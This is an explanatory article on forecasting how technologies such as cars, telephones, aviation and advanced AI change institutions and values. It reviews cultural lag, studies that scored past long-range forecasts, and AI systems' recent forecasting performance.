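# Forecasting how advanced AI will change institutions and values

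## What second-order social change means

Second-order social change is change in institutions, habits or values that follows as people adapt to what a new technology does for them. The technology's first-order effect is what it does directly for its users, such as a car making a trip faster. For about a century, social scientists have studied how direct effects lead to social change, beginning with factories, cars and radio. Governments took up the subject in the 1960s because officials wanted to know what other effects a technology would have before they funded or permitted it.

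People who make long-range forecasts (ten or more years ahead) often describe future machines in detail but write little about the families, laws, jobs and moral views of the people who will use them. Critics have long complained about this omission. Evidence can show, at least partly, whether the complaint is fair and whether the omission does any damage. The growth of artificial intelligence (AI) has made both questions somewhat urgent.

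### The car, step by step

Walking ten miles takes about three hours, and driving takes less than half an hour. The time saved is a first-order effect of the car. The buyer gets it on the first day, and nobody else has to do anything.

Some car owners eventually notice that they can work in the city and live ten miles outside it. The habit of driving to work depends on people's decisions as well as on what an engine can do. When enough households make the same choice, builders put up houses on farmland that no tram reaches. These suburbs are designed for every household to have a car, so even people who don't want one need one to live there. Shops follow their customers, and a family that used to walk to the grocer every day drives to a supermarket once a week. Courtship changes because a couple with a car can get away from their parents at home. Ideas of what unmarried people may decently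 do change too, though the car is only one of several reasons. Legislatures write speed limits and licensing rules, and courts work out who pays after a collision.

The steps do not form a single sequence. Collisions began with the first cars, so traffic law did not depend on the growth of suburbs. Railways and electric trams had produced suburbs before most families owned a car, and governments built the roads that let the car produce more of them. The boundary between the technology and its effects is also unclear. In a text on assessment methods, the National Academies counted dealers, service stations, the highway program, traffic police, the relevant tort law and liability insurance as part of "the automobile". By that definition, traffic law is part of the car. A narrower definition that covers only the vehicle is more useful for judging forecasts, because a forecaster who predicted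 the vehicle in 1890 had not also predicted the insurance.

The American sociologist William Ogburn, who also made forecasts, analysed inventions in much this way. According to Otis Dudley Duncan's 1959 appreciation, reprinted as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, Ogburn looked first for new uses and habits and then for "derivative effects" linked in a chain of causes. He enjoyed speculating about a chain from the tin can to the falling birth rate. If a forecaster is 80% sure of each of five links, given the one before, the probability of the whole chain is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

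Ogburn thought that influence shrinks along the chain. That may hold on average, but there are important exceptions. For example, where a family lives probably affects it more than the minutes it saves on any one trip. Black (1971) observed in *Technology Assessment* that unsought consequences have sometimes been as important as the ones people sought.

### Where the term comes from

The term goes back to the American space program. In 1962 NASA gave the American Academy of Arts and Sciences a grant to study the long-range effects of space exploration on American life. The Academy's *Space Exploration and Society* lists three books from the project. *The Railroad and the Space Program* (1965) drew on a historical analogy for guidance. *Social Indicators* (1966) dealt with measuring how well a society is doing, which is necessary for detecting the effects. *Second-Order Consequences* (1969),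 by Raymond Bauer with Richard Rosenbloom and Laure Sharp, gave the subject its name.

Writers after Bauer have not all defined second-order effects the same way. Black, an economist at George Washington University, defined the first-order effect as the goal that a program's sponsors seek, and second-order effects as by-products that they neither wanted nor looked for. His definition sorts effects by intention, while the one at the head of this section sorts them by causal route, and the two give different results in some cases. Exhaust fumes are second-order under Black's definition because they are an unwanted by-product, but first-order by causal route because they come straight out of the car and no one has to adapt for them to appear. If a government builds a motorway to move people out of a crowded city, the resulting suburb is an intended effect, so Black would call it first-order,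 but it is second-order by causal route because it depends on people moving there.

Not all of Black's own examples fit his definition either. He classed lower welfare spending as a second-order consequence of job training, although the program's sponsors would welcome it and might cite it in the program's favour. Joseph Coates's 1976 definition of technology assessment, the kind of policy study that grew up around these questions, lists the properties separately. As quoted in *Technology Assessment*, a page from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), it emphasizes consequences that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". An effect can be any one of these without being the others. The study of unintended consequences has a separate origin, which the encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences* traces to a 1936 essay by the sociologist Robert Merton on purposeful action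 in general.

The causal route is the better criterion for scoring forecasts. Intentions are hard to establish fifty years later, and a forecaster who foresaw suburbs deserves credit whether or not anybody wanted them.

### Cultural lag

In 1922 Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions and the adjustment of the customs, laws and beliefs that had fitted the old conditions. One of his examples was American forests. Cutting freely was a sensible policy while trees were plentiful and people few, but it continued after population and industry grew and the forests shrank. Ogburn judged that the country should have begun large-scale conservation in about the 1870s, but he found no real conservation policy before 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century. The encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* describes another of his examples, road building,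 which took some time to catch up with the speed of cars.

Institutions sometimes lag behind technology because nobody has yet thought of the new institution. More often, Ogburn believed, the idea exists but does not spread. Germany had a scheme to compensate injured workers in 1884, yet American states went on leaving such workers to sue their employers. One obstacle was that most state legislatures met only every two years. Another was that factory workers needed the law, but society as a whole had to pass it. Moral approval of existing institutions also slows change, since people defend monogamy or a constitution in a way that they do not defend a type of engine. Ogburn expected institutions less closely tied to industry to adjust more slowly, so business organisation would adapt quickly to industrial change, city government more slowly, and a general philosophy such as laissez-faire more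 slowly still.

Black gives an older example of who needs the law. When New England mills dammed rivers for power, the doctrine of riparian rights already protected downstream water users, whose injury was direct and easy to foresee. It did nothing about squalid housing or bad conditions inside the mills.

The theory is weakest in how it chooses a lag's starting date. To measure the forestry lag, Ogburn had to decide when conservation ought to have begun, which is partly a judgement about good policy. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the idea, reports that critics attacked it as subjective, and says it survived because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial. The charge of subjectivity is sound for measured lags. It applies less to the simpler observation that institutions often change years or decades after machines do, because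 a historian can date the machines and the statutes without deciding that anything was overdue.

### Institutions, values and preferences

An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as marriage, wage labour, schools or courts. A value is a person's or group's lasting view of what is good or right, such as the view that a woman of twenty may go out with whomever she likes. A preference is a person's ranking of options at a given time, such as preferring to drive rather than take the bus this morning. Preferences may or may not reflect a person's values. For example, a smoker who means to give up may still prefer to have a cigarette now.

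Institutions and values can change separately. A legislator could vote for workers' compensation without changing their opinion on whether an injured worker deserves help, because the law changed only who pays and how soon. Most people in a country may come to accept divorce while the law still makes it nearly impossible.

Changes in preferences, values and institutions require different kinds of evidence. An experimenter can shift a preference and measure the shift in one afternoon. To show that a value has changed, researchers need surveys repeated over years, and to show that an institution has changed, they need statutes, court records and statistics on what people do. If a chatbot changes how someone ranks two policies, that is weak evidence that a marriage law will change. The distinction also matters to anyone who builds an AI system to serve people's preferences, because the system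 may alter those preferences.

### Three ways to treat society in a forecast

The simplest way to forecast a new technology's effects is to assume the rest of society stays the same. A forecaster in 1900 who did this would predict that families with cars would go to the same shops and the same church, but get there faster.

LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* defines technological determinism as the theory that technology determines a society's structure and values. This theory allows for social change but attributes it to technology. A determinist would predict suburbs from the car alone, but Los Angeles and Amsterdam both adopted the car and developed differently. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg argues in *From Essentialism to Constructivism* that the old determinism overestimated technology's independent impact on social life, and that most scholars have given it up for views that leave more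 room for cultural variety.

Ogburn was almost a determinist. He thought an invention became more or less inevitable once enough earlier inventions had accumulated, and his evidence was how often inventors arrive at the same thing independently. But he did not think that technology always changes first. He wrote that in India during the early years of Buddhism, religion drove the changes in the rest of the culture.

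A forecaster can also treat technology and society as changing together, each influencing the other. Black, for example, regarded the home appliance as a response to the disappearance of domestic servants. Society also influences technology through politics. *Assessing Technological Innovations* (2022) describes the technology assessment of the late 1960s as an effort to counter the idea that technology alone determines everything, and to give policymakers more options. Black wanted forecasts to give a separate probability distribution over outcomes for each policy a government might choose, rather than the single future a determinist offers.

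This last approach is the most realistic of the three and the hardest to use. Feenberg complains that the newer studies have split technology into so many particular cases that the large questions get lost. Forecasters have a similar worry, because if everything depends on local circumstances, the past offers few regularities to project. A forecast with a branch for every policy may also be too loose to disprove.

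### The claim and how to test it

The claim is that long-range forecasts change the technology but hold institutions and values fixed. Black made a similar observation in 1971, writing that model-builders traditionally simplify by leaving out second-order effects.

A forecaster who does not mention social change is not necessarily assuming that society will stay fixed. Someone who forecasts battery prices without mentioning marriage has assumed nothing about marriage, because the answer does not depend on it. A forecaster who extends an existing trend, say in family size, is not holding society fixed, even if the forecast never connects the trend to a machine. Ogburn, for one, thought that social trends rarely turn suddenly. Road traffic forecasts, however, can depend on a mistaken assumption that society is fixed. Black called the errors of highway engineers notorious, and one way to make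 such an error is to count the cars that existing residents will drive on a widened road and forget that the road will change where people live.

Forecasts that date and describe new machines in detail but assume that the household or workplace will stay the same would support the claim. So would scored predictions that are markedly less accurate on social questions than on technical ones of similar difficulty. Correct predictions of particular changes in law or morals, made in terms definite enough to check, would count against it, provided they were more than a few lucky guesses selected from a large literature. Evidence that forecasters predict technology just as badly would also count against it.

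Forecasters may hold society fixed and lose little accuracy by doing so, because of cultural lag. If institutions take twenty-five years to respond to a technology, a ten-year forecast that assumes they stay the same will often be nearly right. The assumption causes serious errors only over longer periods or when the technology develops unusually fast.

AI is improving unusually fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year. This growth rate is more certain than the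 horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AI is also already widely used, by 1.2 billion people a week according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). These figures bear on how far institutions may lag behind the technology, though they can't show what a future school or court will look like. The Texas legislature, for example, still meets in regular session only every two years, and at METR's rate time horizons would grow about a hundredfold between sessions.

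## Long-range forecasts that have been scored against outcomes

Scoring a forecast requires a clear prediction, a date, and a reliable record of what happened. It also helps to know how sure the forecaster was. Long-range forecasts often lack at least one of these, so few researchers have scored them in large numbers, and those few have mostly looked at machines, populations and economies. A 1976 study directly compared predictions of technology with predictions of its effects.

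### A hundred inventions by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds rate each prediction on a five-point scale, where 1 or 2 meant it had come true and 3 meant it had not yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

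The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, the widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts straight to homes, and the many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation (for both short and long periods), ground-based missile defence, and nuclear explosives for excavation and mining. When Albright sorted the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with no more than 50% in any other field. He asked whether Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing unusually predictable. If so, forecasters do best when they can extend a steady trend, and those forecasting social change could hope for similar results only on subjects that have one.

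How good a 45% success rate is depends on how likely Kahn and Wiener thought the innovations were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to come true. That would make them far too confident. For comparison, he cites a review of laboratory studies in which untrained people who said they were 90% sure of an answer to a general knowledge question were right 70% to 80% of the time.

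Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the innovations each had "a great likelihood" of happening, which Muehlhauser puts at between 65% and 90%. Even at 65%, 90 forecasts should produce about 58 successes. Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of about 83%. If everything on the main list was likelier than everything on the second, each of the 100 forecasts had a probability above 83%. Kahn and Wiener may not have separated the lists that strictly, though, and "give or take a factor of five" sounds like a rough estimate. They were overconfident on either reading, but more so on the stronger one.

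Muehlhauser is more cautious about how good the forecasts were. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts on the same 100 items, so there is no baseline to show which ones were obvious at the time. Some wording, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", was too vague to judge consistently, and the judges disagreed widely on how many forecasts had come true. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future in the book, although Muehlhauser found hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions.

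Albright's judges found that fewer than half of the technical forecasts that Kahn and Wiener had picked as very likely were right by 2000. This weakens the assumption, behind the usual complaint about futurists, that they at least get the machines right. The judges rated only the technical list, so we can't tell from their ratings whether Kahn and Wiener were better at forecasting machines than society.

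### 435 forecasts from sixteen documents

Open Philanthropy later funded a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins's team at Bryce Space and Technology, an American consultancy, extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from sixteen documents published between 1964 and 2000. The documents included *The Year 2000*, *Limits to Growth*, NASA space plans and United Nations projections. The team set aside eight forecasts as impossible to assess and was able to check 435 of the rest against outcomes.

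About a third of the forecasts succeeded. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within a margin on either side of the predicted date equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. A 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003, while a 1967 forecast for 2000 had a margin of almost ten years each way. If the document gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within that range.

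| Domain | Forecasts scored | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 30% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 18% |

The percentages are as Mullins reports them, although the counts in the last two rows give figures closer to 29% and 19%. Economic forecasts did significantly worse than the others, while the gap between demographics and technology could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Populations are probably easier to forecast than economies because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. Method may also explain part of the difference, since just over half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did worse than trend extrapolation in the study as a whole.

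None of the six domains covers values or institutions, so the study can't show that social forecasts do worse than technical ones, though people sometimes read the poor economic results that way. A few of the forecasts do touch on institutions, because a statistical office counts something relevant. One was that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. That share depends on how families divide work and what people think of working mothers, but the forecaster didn't have to predict either.

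Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from expert judgement 16%. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, so their low success rate may reflect the faults of that report rather than of experts in general. One of its forecasts was that by 1984 the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon that one soldier could carry, but the American army had already introduced such a weapon, the bazooka, in 1942.

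Mullins found nearly the same success rate for ten-year forecasts (34%), those of 11 to 20 years (33%) and longer ones (36%). Distance may still affect accuracy, because the 30% rule allows an error of nine years either way for a thirty-year forecast but only three for a ten-year one.

The evidence that the forecasting methods beat guesswork is even weaker. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that all seven methods did better. But the statistical test could show only that a method was worse than guessing, and Mullins counted every method not shown to be worse as better. Expert judgement succeeded 17% of the time after Mullins removed outliers, which is below the guessing rate.

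Open Philanthropy did not find the guessing baseline convincing either, and advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. It also objected that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. This approach works reasonably well for a growing population. If someone in 1980 predicted 6.35 billion people by 2000 and the world reached that number three years late, most people would call it a near miss. But the approach works badly for something like an unemployment rate, which can pass the same level several times in a decade.

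### What can be scored

Mullins's team could not verify 326 of the 761 forecasts they considered specific enough to assess. Open Philanthropy had also chosen the documents partly for their analytical rigour, so the sample excluded vaguer literature.

Examples in Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting show that a forecast's wording affects how easily it can be scored. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be checked against fuel economy data. Checking a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 requires first deciding what counts as reliable. A 1983 forecast about an institution has the same problem. It was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000, and it defined neither "large" nor "significant".

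Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast put the United States population aged 14 and older at 232 million in 2000, but Mullins's team found two sources that disagreed, one of which started counting at 15. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia, or gross national product, a measure that went out of general use in the 1990s. Forecasts about institutions are especially prone to this problem because changes in an institution can change what the statistics count. A researcher scoring a 1967 forecast of the number of marriages in 2020, for example, would have to decide whether to include marriages between two men, which the forecaster had probably never considered.

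Values and institutions may therefore be missing from the scored forecasts because forecasters ignored them or because they wrote about them too loosely to score. Success rates don't show which explanation is right, so finding out requires reading the documents.

The historian Wise (1976) compared the accuracy of predictions about new technology with that of predictions about its effects, which Mullins's categories don't allow. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* covers predictions that Americans made over those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. This is the best direct evidence that forecasters predict technology better than they predict its consequences.

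Some of that gap exists because predictions about an invention's effects on society usually depend on being right about the invention as well. If half of the predicted inventions arrive, and forecasters are right about the effects of 80% of those, only 40% of their predictions about effects will come true. They would score lower on society than on technology despite understanding society rather well.

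Wise also found that predictions of a continuing status quo were about as accurate as predictions of change. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specialist knowledge was not related to it at all.

### Borders and bombs over 25 years

A better test would ask forecasters for probabilities on questions worded in advance so that the answers could be scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this on a small scale in 1988 and 1997, as a side project to a larger study of political experts, and the last answers came in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

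Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock counted people as specialists if the subject was a large part of their professional work. The others were well-educated generalists.

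The researchers used the Brier score, which is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly more accurate, averaging 0.034 to the generalists' 0.057. When specialists gave an event a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, the two groups were about equally accurate, with specialists averaging 0.097 and generalists 0.092, and both beat a rule that gave every case the true average rate of change. Error grew with the length of the forecast 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

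Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on proliferation because the engineering needed for a bomb follows well-understood principles, while political science has fewer reliable rules about secession. The proliferation specialists may instead have happened to hold beliefs that suited those 25 years, and the study is too small to settle which explanation is right. The researchers concede that they made accurate forecasts more likely by asking easy questions about slow-moving subjects in a calm period of history.

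Nuclear proliferation and borders changed slowly, so someone who always predicted no change over 25 years would have been right on 37 of the 42 proliferation questions and 31 of the 40 border questions. They would also have missed every border change, as well as India, Pakistan and North Korea becoming declared nuclear powers. Someone who assumes that institutions will stay fixed over a few decades can be right most of the time and still miss the changes people most wanted to know about.

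The forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up over time. If an event has probability *f* in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Someone who gives a border a 10% chance of changing within five years, and expects the risk to stay steady, should give it a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, within twenty-five years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or higher gave figures for longer horizons that were below what the formula implied. They may have stuck too closely to their first number or expected the risk to fall. Their border forecasts were on average too low at all three horizons, though the shortfall was statistically clear only at five years.

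This study comes closer to institutions than Mullins's did, since a border is a legal arrangement. But the forecasters were judging disputes between and within states, and nuclear weapons were the only new technology for which they were asked to predict how people would respond.

### Public attitudes, month by month

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, tested forecasts of public attitudes. It invited teams of social and behavioural scientists to predict twelve American measures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021: support for the two main parties, political polarization, life satisfaction, positive and negative feeling on social media, and six measures of explicit and implicit bias concerning Asian Americans, African Americans, and gender and careers. Eighty-six teams entered. A second round in November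 2020 drew 120 teams, who forecast the remaining six months using newer data.

Every team received at least three years of monthly figures. The organisers gave the same figures to 802 members of the American public and asked them for forecasts. The organisers also made forecasts with three crude statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk (roughly, the latest value plus random changes like those of the past) and a straight trend line.

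On average, the scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than the public's. They were significantly more accurate on four measures (life satisfaction, polarization and the two kinds of gender–career bias) and no different on the other eight. The scientists beat all three statistical methods on only one measure in the first round, explicit gender–career bias, and on five in the second, when they did clearly worse than the trend line on polarization. Even the best five forecasts for each measure were less accurate than a simple linear regression about half the time.

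Teams did better if they combined several disciplines, or if a member had published on the topic or entered a forecasting tournament before. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones. Forecasts that used past data were more accurate than those based on theory or intuition alone, which made up about 40% of the total. In the first round, only the forecasts that used data beat the public's. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. These differences were all small compared with the differences between topics. Party support, negative feeling and bias against African Americans were among the hardest to predict.

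Forecasts usually become less accurate the further ahead they reach, but in the first round the teams were less accurate for the first six months than for the last six. Many had started from the latest figures, which ended in March 2020, and expected little change. During the first six months of the pandemic, several measures moved unusually far from their past levels. Over the following months they began to return to those levels, so the same forecasts became more accurate.

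The Forecasting Collaborative acknowledges that scientists might do better in normal times. A year is also too short to test a long-range forecast. An attitude that changes mainly as older people die and younger ones replace them hardly moves in a year, so a forecast of no change is difficult to beat over that period but could be badly wrong after thirty years. The measures were also sometimes indirect. The organisers estimated life satisfaction from the words people used on Twitter, and took the bias scores from volunteers who chose to visit a research website.

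In the tournaments, training in social science gave little advantage on average in predicting how American attitudes would change over a year. The tournaments included no technical questions, so they can't show that attitudes are harder to forecast than technical developments.

### AI forecasters

AI systems are now about as good as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a website for forecasting contests. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03 points.

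The professionals have kept part of their lead. In the same contest, four of the ten beat every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed them by about 12 points per question. But in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from its own benchmark that the best systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recounts that a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in August, when AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups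 are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

These contests cover events within months. A typical question from spring 2026 was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Skill at this may carry over to longer forecasts, since both depend on finding a sensible base rate and departing from it only with good reason. But quarterly car deliveries have a long published record, and forecasting them doesn't require guessing how millions of people will rearrange their lives around something new.

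Researchers also can't fairly test a current AI system's long-range forecasting by giving it old questions, because its training text already includes what happened. A good score on ten-year questions from 2016 might show only that the answers were in that text. Researchers will have to wait until 2036 to fairly test the ten-year forecasts that AI systems make in 2026.

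## What past forecasters wrote about institutions and values

Many well-known twentieth-century forecasters wrote about how people would live as well as about machines. Some underestimated social change, predicting that households in 2000 would have robots but assuming that women would still be housewives. Others overestimated it, expecting most paid work to disappear or politics to fade away, and neither happened.

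### Keynes on income, hours and money

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes tried to picture economic life a hundred years later. He first gave the essay as a talk to small societies in 1928, including one at Winchester College, and expanded it in June 1930, after the Depression had begun.

In 1930, Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high after a century, which requires average growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He supposed that capital might grow by 2% a year, and thought that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year. His optimism also depended on there being no important wars and no important growth in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has quadrupled since 1930. His income prediction was still roughly right,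 because average income in Britain and the United States is already more than four times its 1930 level.

Keynes was wrong about how people would use their rising incomes. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only if meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He thought that once people had met their absolute needs, they would prefer to spend their energy on other things. They would still want some work, and could share out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. Full-time employees in Britain and America still work more than twice that. Keynes admitted that the desire for superiority might be insatiable, which was one reason his forecast could fail, but he gave it little weight.

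In *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, published by Project Syndicate, the economist Kaushik Basu says Keynes predicted that technology would remove the need for work, and judges him "far off the mark". That judgment is fair about working hours but too harsh about income. Basu also overstates the prediction, since Keynes expected that "for many ages to come" nearly everybody would need some work to be contented.

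Keynes also predicted that morals would change once the accumulation of wealth no longer mattered much to society. People would regard the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", and would discard customs they had kept only because they encouraged saving. Keynes wrote in 1930 that avarice and usury must remain "our gods" for at least another hundred years, so the change isn't due until 2030 at the earliest. Readers often count the prediction as failed already. There is little sign of it coming true, but Keynes gave no latest date, so nobody can show that it has failed.

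Keynes assumed that households would barely change. As evidence that leisure might make people miserable, he pointed to the wives of the well-to-do, who no longer had to cook, clean and mend but could find nothing they liked better. He did not consider that such women might take paid jobs. Married women later did so in large numbers, and many couples now have two paid jobs where he would have expected one. This pushed up families' total working hours, which he had forecast would fall.

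### Ogburn on social trends and aircraft

Ogburn directed the research for *Recent Social Trends* (1933), the report of a committee that President Hoover had appointed. He and his colleagues started from changes already under way in American society rather than from new machines. In *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 special issue of *Daedalus*, the sociologist Daniel Bell cited their expectations about cities, education and medical care as evidence that the social future is relatively easy to predict. In the same issue, Fred Iklé, who worked on defence and forecasting, noted that the committee had listed inventions in communication and increasing leisure among the coming problems. He thought these problems were closer to the concerns of 1967 than the forecasts made in the twenty years after the report, when people were still preoccupied with the Depression.

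Iklé was less impressed by the committee's belief that nobody could predict depressions, let alone control them. The belief seemed needlessly pessimistic in 1967, but wiser after the 2008 financial crisis.

In 1946 Ogburn and two colleagues published *The Social Effects of Aviation*, a book about how flying would affect family life, population, cities and international relations. Dominick Pisano, a curator at the Smithsonian's air museum, praises it in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*. He calls Ogburn a voice of restraint at a time of "intense and misguided optimism", because Ogburn studied what ordinary people thought about flying rather than relying on the industry's promoters.

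Ogburn still made some poor predictions. He expected aviation to slow population growth because families would choose owning and running an aircraft over having another child. Few families bought aircraft, and American births rose for another decade. He had allowed for the family to change, but his forecast depended on several steps, like his chain from the tin can to the birth rate, and he was wrong about the first.

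Promoters of private flying often predicted a new vehicle but assumed that the rest of life would stay the same. Turchin, a scientist who studies historical trends, quotes a 1951 prediction of a personal helicopter that would carry two people and land on the owner's lawn. The forecaster assumed that the owner would still live in a house with a lawn.

Ogburn was more careful about newspapers sent by radio and printed in the home. In a 1947 passage reproduced in Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist*, he wrote that nobody knew how much people would use them, since an ordinary printed newspaper was a cheap substitute. He thought farmers might have more reason to want them, because their papers arrived late. In 1967 Bell listed the home-printed newspaper among the gadgets that had failed to appear, which justified Ogburn's doubts at the time. By 2010 those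 doubts would have looked too cautious, because many readers no longer needed a delivered paper, although they got their news through a screen and not the machine he described.

### The telephone

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool examined what experts and others had said the telephone would do to people's lives. He compared their forecasts with later events and asked which methods had worked. He found that the best forecasters, including Alexander Graham Bell, combined technical knowledge with a sense of what customers would pay for.

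*The Folly of Technological Solutionism* (Prusak, 2013) recalls from a book that people in the early twentieth century had high hopes for a world in which everyone had a telephone. For the Chicago world's fair of 1893, one forecaster had predicted that "each well-to-do man will have a telephone in his residence", according to *Has Futurism Failed?* (Rejeski and Olson). He correctly foresaw telephones in homes but assumed they would remain a luxury. By the middle of the twentieth century, most American households had one.

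Pool's work also shows why the effects of even a familiar invention are hard to predict. The telephone helped companies run offices in skyscrapers, where messengers would otherwise have filled the lifts, and helped families move to distant suburbs without losing touch. A forecaster could have made a good case either that the telephone would concentrate cities or that it would spread them out.

In a 1968 collection of forecasts for 2018, John Pierce of Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, predicted that pictures, text and the remote control of computers would eventually become almost as universal as the telephone. He didn't assume that society would stay the same, but he didn't try to say how it would change, writing, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess."

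The historian Jill Lepore read the whole collection fifty years later. As quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), she concluded that inventors had produced most of the expected machines, but that the consequences were "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968", a common complaint about futurists. She rated the predictions about machines more favorably than Albright's judges did the technical forecasts in *The Year 2000*, fewer than half of which they judged successful. This may be partly because inventors had fifty years to produce the machines in her collection and only 33 to produce those in *The Year 2000*. She was also giving an overall impression rather than scoring each forecast.

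### The Commission on the Year 2000

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up its Commission on the Year 2000 in 1965, chaired by Bell, and published its first papers in the 1967 issue of Daedalus. The members included economists, lawyers, biologists and psychologists. They wanted to describe alternative futures the country could choose among, and said they could not predict the future.

Bell disliked the popular forecasts of the time, which he thought were mostly about gadgets. He quoted Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who had told a women's political club that by 2000 "housewives" would probably have a robot maid with one large eye and several arms. Seaborg is an example of a forecaster who predicts new technology but assumes institutions will stay the same. He expected households to still have housewives even when a robot could do the housework.

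Bell expected the United States of 2000 to be more like that of 1967 than different, at least in its gadgets. He looked for change from four sources: technology, the spread of goods and privileges from the few to the many, shifts in the structure of society such as the move from manufacturing to services, and America's relations with other countries. His example of the second was higher education, though women's demand for the opportunities that men had would also have fit naturally there.

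About thirty years later, Time's *Can The Millennium Deliver?* credited the Commission with foreseeing the communications revolution, the growth of services, genetic engineering and threats to privacy. It also reported Bell's concession that the Commission had failed to mention the dramatic change in the role of women. About 41% of American women were in the labour force in 1967 and about 60% in 2000. That share had been rising for decades before the Commission met, so its members could have predicted the change by extending the trend.

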